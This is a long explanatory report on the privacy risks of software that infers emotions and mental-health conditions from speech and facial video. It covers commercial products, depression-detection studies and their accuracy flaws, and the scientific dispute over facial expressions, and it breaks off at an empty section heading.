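# Privacy risks of inferring emotional states from speech and facial video

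## What do emotion-inferring systems do, and where are they used?

Emotion inference software assigns a person an emotional state, such as anger or sadness, based on a recording of their voice or face. The wider field is called affective computing, a term Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology coined in a 1995 technical report. According to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, today's commercial products date from the early 2010s, when deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples) spread through industry. Companies now sell this software for use in customer calls, job interviews, video meetings and shops.

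The privacy risk is that a recording contains more than the person meant to share. When someone phones about a bill, the audio also carries paralinguistic information, which is what a voice conveys apart from the words, such as pitch, loudness, pace and voice quality. Software can use these signals to estimate the caller's mood, age and gender, and to detect possible signs of illness. Computer scientists call this attribute inference, which means predicting a trait or state of a person from data they gave for another purpose.

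### From recording to score

When a customer calls an insurer to complain, emotion-analysis software can connect to the telephone system that already captures the audio. *Turning talk into actionable data* (2026), a release from the Johannesburg technology company iOCO, describes one such product, AuthentIQ, which measures the emotional state of both the customer and the agent while they speak.

The software next computes features, numbers that summarise the sound. In older systems, researchers chose these features by hand, including pitch (the fundamental frequency, or the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate), energy (roughly, loudness), the pace of speech, and voice quality. Voice quality includes spectral tilt, the balance between low and high frequencies, which differs between a breathy voice and a pressed one. Dutta (2026) recounts in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken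 Language* that researchers first standardised very large feature sets and then cut them down. The best-known compact set, eGeMAPS, has 88 parameters. In the experiment in *Investigating the Impact of Word Informativeness on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), these parameters include the mean and standard deviation of pitch, loudness and spectral tilt over a segment of speech, so each segment becomes a list of 88 numbers.

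A model then maps the list to an emotion. Developers train it on recordings that human raters have labelled, so the model learns to reproduce the raters' impression of a speaker and not the speaker's own account of the feeling. (Many psychologists doubt that the one is a good guide to the other.)

Some models return a category, while others return scores on continuous scales. *Usefulness of Emotional Prosody in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) gives the usual definitions of three such scales: valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal runs from calm to excited, and dominance is the degree of control or power associated with the emotion. Anger and sadness both have low valence, but anger has higher arousal. For the complaining customer, the software might return either "angry" or a low valence score with a high arousal score.

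AuthentIQ shows the customer's emotions in a small display on the agent's screen during the call, which iOCO says lets the agent calm a tense conversation or pick the right moment to close a sale. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) interviewed union representatives at eight British call centres, who said that an agent's own sentiment-related metrics can affect the variable part of their pay by up to 40 per cent.

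A video interview goes through much the same stages, with images added. In 2018 Airtame, a maker of screen-sharing devices, hired the Munich company Retorio to help sort applications, which could number in the hundreds for a single job. According to Scientific American, candidates record 60-second answers to two or three questions. Retorio's algorithm analyses their facial expressions, voices and the text of their answers, then profiles them on five personality traits, including conscientiousness and neuroticism. Recruiters receive a list that ranks candidates by how well their profiles fit the job.

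Hu, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *OpenFace 3.0*, set out the image side in detail for an open-source toolkit. A detector finds the face in each frame and aligns it. A second network places landmarks, which are fixed points around features such as the eyes and mouth; the training images carry 68 or 98 of them. A third network condenses the whole face into a list of numbers. The toolkit joins this list to the landmarks and feeds the combined description to three modules:

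- The first detects action units, the elementary facial movements (a raised inner brow, a pulled lip corner) in the Facial Action Coding System of the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen.
- The second estimates the direction of gaze.
- The third assigns one of eight emotions.

The emotion module works directly from the combined description, not from the action-unit module's output, so it produces a label such as "happy" without a list of muscle movements to justify it. The whole system runs in real time on ordinary hardware.

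That design reflects a general change from features that people chose to representations that networks learn. In speech, developers start from a large network such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM, which has already been trained on unlabelled audio to predict masked stretches of sound. In *Efficient Finetuning for Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition in the Age of Transformers*, Sampath, Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025) trained wav2vec 2.0 further on part of a collection of 151,654 labelled podcast segments from 2,172 speakers, and used other parts to choose the best model and test it. The network turns raw sound into a list of numbers for each short slice of time. The software averages these lists over the recording, and two small output layers turn the average into a valence score and an arousal score (which the paper calls activation). Retraining only the last three of the network's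 twelve main layers worked as well as retraining all twelve and fitted on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, so building a speech emotion model no longer takes a large laboratory.

Learned representations make it harder to find out what a score is based on. With 88 named parameters, an auditor can at least ask whether loudness or pitch drove the result, but the numbers inside a learned representation have no such names. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) describes them as mixing emotional tone inseparably with the sounds of the words. British call-centre agents also struggle to find out what their scores are based on. Pannini and Benassi report that developers and managers typically assure agents that the software analyses only the technical content of a conversation, while many of the union representatives suspect that tone counts and that accents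 may affect the score. At least one large supplier, Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, openly describes its voice tone analysis as a joint analysis of the words and the sound.

### Identity, state and trait

A single recording can reveal who a person is (identity), how they feel now (state), and what more lasting traits or conditions they have. States include being angry, tired or at ease, and traits and conditions include age, personality and depression. Speech researchers have long treated states and traits as separate problems. For example, *Paralinguistics in Speech and Language*, a survey of the field, describes a 2010 research competition with one task on speaker traits and another on speaker states.

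A system can infer a person's emotional state without learning their name, but vendors often address only identity when they respond to privacy worries. Scientific American found that most companies that capture faces in public say their data are anonymous and should therefore concern nobody. AWS's *Amazon Chime SDK launches call analytics* (2023) lists speaker search and voice tone analysis as two functions of the call-analytics product that Amazon launched in March 2023. Speaker search converts a caller's voice into a voiceprint, a numerical template that can distinguish one speaker from others, and compares it with a database of known voices. Voice tone analysis predicts whether the caller's sentiment is negative, neutral or positive. According to the AWS documentation, a business can enable either function without the other, so a call centre could score every caller's mood without making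 any voiceprints.

Emotion-inferring systems can expose traits such as gender and age as well as emotional states. At a government purchasing conference in Liverpool in February 2020, 24 discreetly placed cameras from the Texas company Zenus captured small contractions of visitors' facial muscles at five to ten frames per second. The software assessed each visitor's gender and age group and looked for signs of "happiness" and "engagement", without needing to identify anyone.

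If the same output reached a salesperson at a stand with only one visitor, the salesperson would learn that the visitor, a woman in her fifties, is unhappy. The salesperson could act on this while she was still there, without needing her name. Zenus instead averages the reactions of many people to compare displays, which exposes each visitor far less. But a company can remove that protection by no longer averaging, even if it never collects a name.

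The three kinds of information are also closely linked inside the models. Hu and colleagues built the emotion recognition in OpenFace 3.0 on a network first trained to recognise individual faces. Engineers have adapted wav2vec 2.0 to recognise both speakers and emotions. Dutta tested how well speech representations built for emotion could detect depression in a collection of 189 clinical interviews.

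Commercial products also combine several kinds of output. A white paper from the voice-analysis company audEERING (2026) lists one product's outputs as arousal, dominance, valence, four emotion categories (angry, happy, neutral and sad), the speaker's gender and age, and a transcript. iMotions' *Overview audEERING* describes a second platform from the company, which analyses vocal biomarkers for research studies. Its description of the technology includes health-related biomarkers.

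### Products in use

The best evidence of current use comes from call centres. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025 and found that 81.3 per cent of agents in telecommunications and finance work under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but software can now score all of them. Employers say this makes assessment more consistent and objective and shows where agents need training. The 81.3 per cent figure is an upper limit for emotion inference from the voice, because it counts recording and some products labelled "sentiment analysis" examine only the words.

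The American insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents' voices, according to a 2026 feature by Ellen Cushing in The Atlantic, as summarised in The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. iOCO markets voice analysis for more purposes, including fraud detection, hiring and employee well-being.

The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) names Imentiv AI, a California start-up that offers to infer job candidates' emotions from their facial expressions and vocal tones. Employers give two main reasons for buying such tools, the volume of applications and distrust of human interviewers. Mark Gray, who ran hiring at Airtame, complained that decisions often came down to whether somebody personally liked a candidate. Gray also produced a chart in which the performance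 of several recent sales recruits tracked their personality scores, but a handful of people at one company is very little evidence.

Cushing tried MorphCast, a program that analyses facial expressions on video, during a meeting with her boss. It rated her as generally "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". She could run it as an individual user, so people other than the employer may also be scoring a meeting. European Union law now forbids most emotion inference at work, but the United States has no equivalent federal ban.

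Evidence from shops and vehicles is older. In an ordinary piece of market research, Zenus told the hotel chain Hilton that an event with puppies and ice cream had engaged guests more than an open bar. In December 2020 the Vancouver company VSBLTY announced a much larger scheme with the Mexican brewer Grupo Modelo to put camera networks in 50,000 convenience stores across Latin America by 2027. VSBLTY's chief executive wanted advertisers to be able to measure audiences in physical places as they already do online. The announcement does not establish how many cameras were installed. Scientific American reported around 2021 that major car manufacturers were building emotion-reading software into coming generations of vehicles, partly to recognise signs of aggressive driving, and that Affectiva supplied in-car systems. The report named no models, so the extent of use on the road is unclear.

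### Tests and patents

Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that Burger King announced a rollout of its headset chatbot, Patty, in 2026, while The Decoder calls it a pilot that evaluates employees' friendliness. Patty is known to track whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", which can be done from a transcript alone. Neither account establishes that the system infers emotion from the sound of the voice.

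The furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs with biosensors for heart rate, breathing rate and nervousness. The office-rental company WeWork developed a prototype for tracking moods through cameras, and possibly listening devices, in its buildings. The Irish Times reported that an uncomfortable smile could earn a high score and that the plan never went beyond the prototype.

Technology companies have also filed patents for more extensive emotion tracking. The Irish Times lists one from Microsoft on recording body language and expressions in meetings, one from Amazon on tracking emotions through the voice, one from Nvidia on inferring emotions from audio, and one from Meta on a wearable device. The newspaper adds that most patents never become products. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft May Use Emotion Detection for Richer Work Meetings* describes a Microsoft design that would let users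 mark a naturally frowning face as "neutral" or keep negative emotions off their avatars.

Meta's filing, submitted in December 2025 and made public on 2 July 2026, is the most expansive. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* quotes the filing's description of an "emotional-state machine learning model" that would interpret verbal and nonverbal cues in recordings of the wearer's day. eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* lists inputs including speech patterns, laughter, sighs, daily activities and when the wearer takes medication. The device would build an emotional profile over time, with the stated purpose of tailoring workouts and coaching to the wearer's mood. Meta says a patent filing should not be taken as evidence of a product in development.

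## What can the same recordings reveal about mental health?

Software can estimate whether a caller is depressed or anxious from the same recording that a call centre uses to score anger. Both estimates rely on much the same features of the voice and face, and differ mainly in how the training recordings were labelled. A depression score exposes more about the caller, because a depressive episode is a medical condition that lasts weeks, while anger may pass before the call ends.

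### Traces in the voice and face

Depression has physical symptoms as well as low mood. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), an investigation of misleading patterns in clinical speech datasets, lists changes in weight, sleep and psychomotor activity (the speed and amount of a person's movement). Speaking requires closely timed movements of the breathing muscles, vocal folds, tongue and lips, so a general slowing tends to be audible. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals*, cite earlier research that found more hesitation, longer pauses and a slower pace in people going through a depressive episode. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) reports that pitch also tends to vary less, making the voice sound flat, but that such markers are subtle and differ between speakers. Some studies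 have also found more jitter, which is small irregularities in the timing of the vocal folds' vibration.

*Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) presents evidence that arousal (how energized an emotion is) is a more important cue to depression than valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is). Some emotion products already output an arousal score, so a client who kept those scores over many calls might hold some of the information a depression detector uses.

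On video, the clearest sign of depression is often reduced movement. *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions* (Guan and Yin, 2026) describes a study that followed patients through a series of clinical interviews. When their depression was more severe, patients moved their heads less and more slowly. Human coders also saw less smiling, fewer downturned mouths and more dimpling at the corners of the mouth, though the difference in smiling was not statistically significant when software measured it. Downturned mouths are usually associated with sadness, so their decrease suggests that a "sad" label from emotion software would be a poor indicator of depression.

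Acute stress is short-lived. It quickens the pulse and tightens muscles, including those of the larynx, which tends to raise the pitch of the voice. Researchers usually study stress by provoking it. In one experiment that Guan and Yin describe, 58 participants went through 11 stressful and neutral tasks while software analysed their facial movements. Detecting a passing reaction to a task in such an experiment does not show that the person has an anxiety disorder.

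### From a questionnaire to a score

Developers train a detector on recordings of people whose mental state they already know something about, and most get that information from a questionnaire. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9) asks how often, over the past two weeks, a person has had each of nine problems, such as poor sleep or low energy. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27, and clinicians commonly take 10 or more as a sign of at least moderate depression. The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven questions. These labels come from the speaker's own answers rather than a rater's impression, but they are not diagnoses. To make a diagnosis, a clinician has to weigh how long the symptoms have lasted, how much they disrupt the person's life and what else might explain them.

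In *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026) describe a model they trained as the machine-learning team of Kintsugi, a company in Berkeley, California. Volunteers from all 50 US states talked for one to three minutes about a neutral subject, such as a favourite holiday or sport, and filled in both questionnaires. The team took the part of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper that converts sound into numbers and added small modules, which they trained to produce one depression score and one anxiety score from 30 seconds of audio.

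The developers trained the model to give a single score that separates people at every possible cut-off on the questionnaire, so the score rises with severity. They also penalised the model for giving different scores to two clips of the same person. Each volunteer recorded all their clips within a few minutes, so a real change in a two-week symptom total could not explain the difference. After training, the developers chose a threshold, and the software flags anyone who scores above it.

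### The Kintsugi study

Mazur and colleagues tested an earlier Kintsugi model on people recruited through social media between February 2021 and July 2022. For five dollars, each participant completed the PHQ-9 and answered the question "How was your day?" on their own phone or computer. The team kept 14,898 adults whose recordings contained at least 25 seconds of speech, trained the model on 10,442 of them, and measured its accuracy on the other 4,456. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it.

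The tool flagged 71.3 per cent of people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 (its sensitivity) and did not flag 73.5 per cent of those who scored lower (its specificity). Both figures exclude 920 people, about a fifth of the test group, for whom the tool recommended further evaluation instead of giving an answer.

Accuracy also differed by sex. Sensitivity was 74.0 per cent for women and 59.3 per cent for men, while specificity was 68.9 per cent for women and 83.9 per cent for men. A woman without depression therefore had a 31 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 16 per cent for a man without depression. According to a supplementary table from Mazur and colleagues, women made up 69.4 per cent of the test group but 77.6 per cent of the false positives. The researchers point to the smaller number of men in the training data. They also suggest that the model may link a more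 masculine voice with a lower likelihood of depression, because depression is less common among men.

### What a flag is worth

People who receive or act on a flag also need the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. In Mazur and colleagues' sample it was 69.3 per cent. That figure does not apply to the general public, because just over 45 per cent of the participants had PHQ-9 scores in the depressed range, whereas the paper puts the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States at 8.6 per cent.

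Suppose instead that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are depressed, and that the software gives everyone an answer at the published rates:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 71 | 29 | 100 |
| Not depressed | 239 | 661 | 900 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

Only 71 of the 310 flags, about 23 per cent, are correct. The group without depression is nine times as large as the group with it, so even a modest error rate in the larger group produces more false flags than correct ones. A negative result is more reliable, since about 96 per cent of unflagged people are not depressed, but the same is true of 90 per cent of the whole group.

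The flag is still informative, because depression is more than five times as common among the people flagged as among the rest (23 per cent against 4 per cent). A tool that is wrong about most of the people it flags can therefore be useful to a clinic, or to an organisation that wants to sort people by risk.

### Later studies of voice and video

Abramenko and colleagues tested their newer Kintsugi model on 5,353 people who were not in its training data. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 71.1 per cent for depression and both 70.7 per cent for anxiety, with no uncertain group set aside. These figures are averages over several questionnaire cut-offs, so they cannot be strictly compared with the earlier model's, but more data and a newer design do not seem to have changed the results much. Limits in the recordings may be part of the reason. The researchers do not expect half a minute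 of talk on an arbitrary subject to determine a person's questionnaire score.

The released model makes no transcript, for privacy reasons. To capture some of the information in the words anyway, the team trained a second audio network to imitate the internal representation that BERT, a language model, produces from a transcript of the same speech. Software may therefore still use what a caller talked about, even if its provider promises not to transcribe the call.

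To separate the effect of the voice from that of the words, the team cloned the voices in 590 test recordings and had every clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. Sensitivity and specificity fell from 70.3 to 61.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This suggests that the voice alone carried some signal and the words added a good deal, although the artificial voices may account for part of the drop.

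Another result casts doubt on what the model measures. People's scores on depression and anxiety questionnaires correlated at 0.846 (1 would be a perfect correlation), but the model's scores for the two conditions correlated at 0.999. A client who bought both scores would therefore learn almost nothing from the second. Both may reflect general distress, but the researchers leave the question open.

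The London company thymia has published stronger results from a richer task, in which people read a text aloud and then described their mood over the past two weeks. Norbury, Fairs and colleagues (2025) used recordings from 30,135 speakers in *A multimodal Bayesian Network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction from voice*. They report accuracy as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the final test, on about 1,500 people, the AUC was 0.84 for depression and 0.83 for anxiety, measured against self-reported symptoms. About 30 per cent of the test group had each condition, and 69 per cent of the people flagged for depression were flagged correctly.

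The paper's likelihood ratios imply a sensitivity of roughly 60 per cent and a specificity of roughly 87 per cent at the chosen threshold. At 10 per cent prevalence, about a third of the flags would be correct. The task also makes detection easier, because a question about recent mood invites much the same answers as the questionnaire. When the researchers gave the model only acoustic and timing information, its AUC for depression fell to 0.78, the same as when it had only the content of the mood answers.

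A video study by Kayış, Çelik and colleagues (2025), *A novel approach to depression detection using POV glasses and machine learning*, used a stricter reference standard on a much smaller group. A clinician wore glasses with a built-in camera and microphone while interviewing 44 patients with major depression and 41 healthy volunteers at a Turkish university hospital. A structured clinical interview had established each patient's diagnosis, and a senior psychiatrist had confirmed it. Software measured gaze, smiling, blinking, head movement and speech timing in four 30-second extracts per person.

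The classifier identified 40 of the 44 patients (a sensitivity of 90.9 per cent) and 32 of the 41 volunteers (a specificity of 78 per cent). Patients smiled less and looked at the interviewer less, while the differences in head movement and speech timing were no longer significant after statistical correction. These rates probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, because all the patients had at least moderate symptoms and the volunteers had no psychiatric history. The study therefore left out the people in between, who are the hardest to classify. Even at these rates, in a population where one person in ten is depressed, fewer than a third of the people the classifier flagged would have depression.

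### New speakers, languages and recording conditions

Many published accuracy figures are far higher than these, some above 95 per cent. One possible explanation is that researchers often cut each interview into short segments. If segments from the same person end up in both the training set and the test set, a model can recognise the voice and repeat the label it learned for that person. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, using DAIC-WOZ, a collection of clinical interviews with 189 people, 56 of them depressed.

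The team built two training sets of the same size, one with some speech from the test speakers and one with none, and used the same test recordings for both. A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model reached 97.65 per cent accuracy in detecting depression when it had trained on the test speakers and 58.74 per cent when it had not. In the first case, it could also identify the speaker, out of 38, about 91 per cent of the time. The best result from any model on new speakers was 70.31 per cent. About 70 per cent of the people in the whole collection are not depressed, so a program that labelled everyone as not depressed might do about as well.

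This changes the privacy risk implied by a very high accuracy figure, because such a system may be poor at detecting depression in a stranger but very good at matching a familiar voice to a label it already holds. Yeh and colleagues also tried training the model to discard identity information. Speaker recognition fell to 67 per cent, but accuracy in detecting depression in new speakers rose only to 62 per cent.

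Kintsugi and thymia both tested on people outside their training sets, so this flaw does not affect their figures. A subtler problem is that a test set from the same source as the training data shares its recording conditions and recruitment methods. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, combined five depression speech collections covering 590 speakers of English, Italian and Mandarin. When they trained on all five and tested on new speakers from the same collections, the AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, depending on how they represented the audio. When they trained on four collections and tested on the fifth, it fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

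Much of the models' apparent skill may have come from recognising which collection a recording came from. In the Italian collection 52 per cent of speakers were depressed, compared with only 11 per cent in one of the Mandarin ones. A program could ignore the speech and give every speaker their collection's rate of depression as a score. Among the 66,000 possible pairs of one of the 150 depressed speakers and one of the 440 others, it would give the depressed speaker the higher score in 39,592 and tie in 12,808. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 45,996 divided by 66,000, or 0.697, which matches or beats most of the real models in the mixed test.

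The models could have taken this shortcut, since software could tell which collection a recording came from at least 97.5 per cent of the time. When Polak and colleagues trimmed the collections so that each had the same rate of depression, the gap between the two kinds of test nearly disappeared for the two audio representations they examined. The experiment shows why a test on the developer's own data is not enough. It does not show that a large commercial model would fail in the same way, because the collections are small and define depression differently, and the models were simple.

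Language is another obstacle. According to *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*, detectors transfer reasonably well among European languages but often fail between tonal languages such as Chinese and non-tonal ones such as English. Within English, Norbury and colleagues found that performance varied little with device or accent. Their depression AUC was 0.83 on laptops and 0.86 on phones and tablets, and nearly the same for British and other accents.

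### From study to product

The medical argument for these tools starts from how seldom doctors screen for depression. Mazur and colleagues cite estimates that they do so in fewer than 4 per cent of US primary care visits, although a national expert panel recommends screening all adults where follow-up is available. When a tool flags a patient in a clinic, a conversation should follow. That may get the patient treated sooner if the flag is right, and a wrong flag takes a few minutes of the patient's time and perhaps causes some unease.

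Kintsugi wanted that process to run without any effort from the patient. *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a slide presentation by its founder and chief executive, Grace Chang, on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website, describes software that listens in the background of an online appointment or care-management call and signals the clinician in real time. Chang presents being "invisible to the patient" as a virtue of the tool. A clinic could tell patients about it beforehand, but they would see no sign of it during the call. The slides name one customer, the behavioural-health platform Dreavita, and report a 19-fold return on its investment. That figure does not measure how often the software's signals were correct.

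Kintsugi never obtained FDA clearance. The company sought it through the De Novo pathway, a route for new kinds of medical device, and held four preparatory meetings with the agency between 2022 and 2025. It also ran a study that compared its tool with clinicians' structured interviews, a better standard than the PHQ-9, but Chang's slides do not include the tool's sensitivity and specificity. The slides refer to a De Novo "submission", but the regulatory consultancy Innolitics wrote in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that the company never managed to file one.

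According to AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, Kintsugi announced its closure on 11 February 2026 and closed because it did not win clearance in time. In the closing letter, *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*, Chang blames timing and a distressed market, and announces that the company will give its technology away. The newer model is now free to download under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Someone has already posted a compressed version, *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights*, in a format used to run models on phones. Its page warns against diagnosis without clinical oversight, but nothing in the download enforces the warning.

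So the regulator's process kept the tool from becoming a cleared medical product, and the closure then made the model available to anyone. A bank, insurer or employer that already records calls could run it on half a minute of speech about any subject. In the worked example, an insurer could raise the premiums of all 310 flagged people, even though 239 of them are not depressed. It would still gain money on average, because depression is more common in the flagged group. No clinician would follow up, and the people flagged might never learn why they paid more. An employer using the model to screen job candidates would also wrongly flag women at nearly twice the rate of men, if the rates in the 2025 study held.

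Such use is a risk, but none has been reported so far. The deployment that Kintsugi documented was clinical. Citeline's *Kintsugi’s AI Software Analyzes Voice For Signs Of Depression, Anxiety* mentions call centres among the intended settings, but describes the tool there as an aid for clinicians. Accuracy on ordinary business calls is also uncertain. The volunteers in the training data were told to avoid background noise, and according to the compressed model's page, noise, several speakers or a language other than English may degrade performance. Whether an inferred depression score legally counts as health data depends on the jurisdiction.

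People who have used mental health services appear to accept clinical use despite these risks, provided they control the recordings. Norbury and colleagues surveyed 230 people in Britain who had a diagnosis and had recently sought help from the National Health Service. Seventy-one per cent were excited by or somewhat interested in voice-based monitoring, and 10 per cent were concerned. When the researchers asked what would make such a tool trustworthy, privacy, security and control over the recordings were among the most common answers. The respondents had volunteered through an online research platform, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most patients.

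### Other conditions in the same recording

Illnesses that impair muscle control can also change the voice. Parkinson's disease often makes it quieter and more monotonous, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) can slur speech. Tenajas and Miraut (2025) discussed neurodegenerative disorders in *The Role of Voice Analysis in Early Detection*, a letter responding to the Kintsugi study. Researchers can already use open collections of patients' voices, including one of people with ALS cited in *Systematic FAIRness Assessment of Open Voice Biomarker Datasets for Mental Health* (2025). Mazur and colleagues note that voice-based detection of ALS-related speech problems performs about as well as their depression tool. These research results do not establish that any call-analysis product screens callers for such diseases.

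Facial video can also reveal a person's pulse. Each heartbeat briefly changes the amount of blood in the skin, which alters the skin's colour too slightly to see but enough for a camera to record. Measuring the pulse this way is called remote photoplethysmography, and it works best on clean footage. Guan and Yin describe an experiment with 25 people sitting still, in which the average error in heart rate rose from 1.7 to 9.5 beats per minute when the researchers compressed the video more heavily. Training the software on video with the same compression reduced the error to 3.5. The compression in an ordinary video call may therefore hide some of the signal, but a determined developer can recover part of it. Many measures of stress require the exact intervals between beats, which an accurate average pulse does not provide. A raised pulse can also result from exercise or medication rather than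 anxiety.

Researchers have applied facial analysis to other conditions, mostly in small or early studies. *A Non-Invasive Approach for Facial Action Unit Extraction* (2025) reviews work on pain and stress, and a five-patient study that estimated the severity of obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Subtle impairments of facial emotion expressions in individuals at ultra-high risk* (2026) used the OpenFace toolkit to measure the expressions of people at high risk of psychosis.

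A person's mental health can also affect how the other person in a conversation behaves. *Using Automated Coding of Nonverbal Behavior During a Suicide Assessment* (2026) reports that interviewers moved their heads less and opened and closed their eyes faster when they spoke with suicidal participants. Blurring only the patient's face would leave that evidence in the video.

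## If the inferences are often wrong, is privacy still harmed?

Emotion inference can harm privacy even though it is often wrong. It is right often enough to expose real feelings, although errors are too common for anyone to treat a single score as fact. People who know that software is scoring them may also change how they behave, whether or not the scores are accurate. Some errors, however, are problems of accuracy rather than privacy. If call-centre software labels a caller angry when she is speaking loudly because she is hard of hearing, it has not exposed a real feeling.

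### The dispute over facial expressions up to 2024

Many commercial products grew out of research by Ekman and Friesen half a century ago. According to Scientific American, they showed photographs of facial expressions to the Fore, an Indigenous group in Papua New Guinea, while a translator gave short descriptions, such as a person smelling something bad. The Fore's answers were nearly identical to those of people in Japan and Brazil. The psychologists concluded that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have an expression that people everywhere understand, a view known as basic emotion theory. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, told the magazine that developers adopted the theory mainly because a short list of emotions suits what their tools can do.

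In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) judged the theory by its reliability (how consistently angry people scowl) and its specificity (how far a scowl indicates anger rather than something else, such as concentration). Software depends heavily on specificity because it has to infer the feeling from the scowl. The review found that people do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that reliability was weak and evidence of specificity was lacking in almost every area of research. The reviewers wrote that it is more accurate to say the commercial technology "detects facial movements, not emotional expressions".

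The review also questioned the method behind the strongest support for the theory, in which participants match a posed face to a word or a story. Participants tested this way agree on the match even when researchers have invented both the emotion and its expression. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* used more open-ended methods and found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania.

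Researchers later disagreed about how to interpret the same numbers. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of whether each of the six emotions occurs together with its predicted expression. The average effect size was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated with the intensity of the expression at 0.30. They concluded that the emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argued that the association between emotions and predicted expressions is larger than 76 per cent of the pooled effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

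Both readings are defensible. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable evidence that feelings and faces are linked, but differences in one account for only about 9 per cent of the differences in the other (0.30 squared), which is far too little to diagnose one person from one face.

Some defenders of basic emotion theory have changed the theory. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and also look for signals in the voice, gaze, head movements and touch. Keltner also co-wrote the largest study from the developers' side, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), with a team that included staff of Google and the emotion-AI company Hume AI. The team collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, along with the viewers' reports of what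 they felt.

A model could predict the average American viewer's feelings about a video from one American's recording with a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.14 for Japan. When the researchers averaged the expressions of everyone who had watched the same video, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80 respectively. Individual reactions vary so much that a single American recording captured only 14.5 per cent of the relevant variation in expression. Averaging 20 people would capture about 77 per cent, according to the study's formula.

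Facial analysis therefore works better on crowds, where it exposes each person least, than on an individual job candidate or employee, who has the most to lose from it.

### What observers see and what people feel

By preschool age, children can show a feeling they do not have. In an experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, researchers promised children a gift for finishing a task, then handed them a beautifully wrapped package containing, for instance, broken sunglasses. The children smiled and said thank you, although their slumped shoulders and remarks about the object suggested disappointment. An observer who correctly noticed a child's smile and concluded that the child was happy would have been wrong about the child's feelings.

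Software trained on raters' impressions has the same problem. In *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Leiden University, Prégent (2026) notes that developers also use self-reports or indirect measures as labels, but that none of these labels gives direct access to a feeling. Self-reports come closest, but people can misremember or rationalise.

Observers also disagree. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) analysed 34,510 judgements of 6,902 voice clips in which speakers tried to express a particular emotion. Individual listeners chose the intended emotion 66 per cent of the time. Taking the most common of five answers for each clip raised the figure to 79 per cent. All five listeners agreed on only about a quarter of the clips, but they were always right about those, so some expressions are clear even though most are not.

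People agreed even less about faces in *Chehre* (2026), where about 30 students judged each of 2,111 expression videos. Their agreement on the best label had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.305, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Recent studies also show a gap between observers and the person observed. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' own emotion labels for messages in simulated customer-service conversations with outside annotators' labels, and found an average alpha of 0.21. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), an AI model described the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.860 to observers' labels in one study and 0.693 to people's own reports in another. Part of that difference may have other causes, because the studies were separate and participants reported their feelings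 only after the robot had finished handing them an object.

A high accuracy figure may mean only that the software predicts observers' judgments well. That may be enough for a call centre that wants to know how its agents sound to customers, but it does not justify telling a manager that an agent *is* angry.

### Accuracy with new people and new recordings

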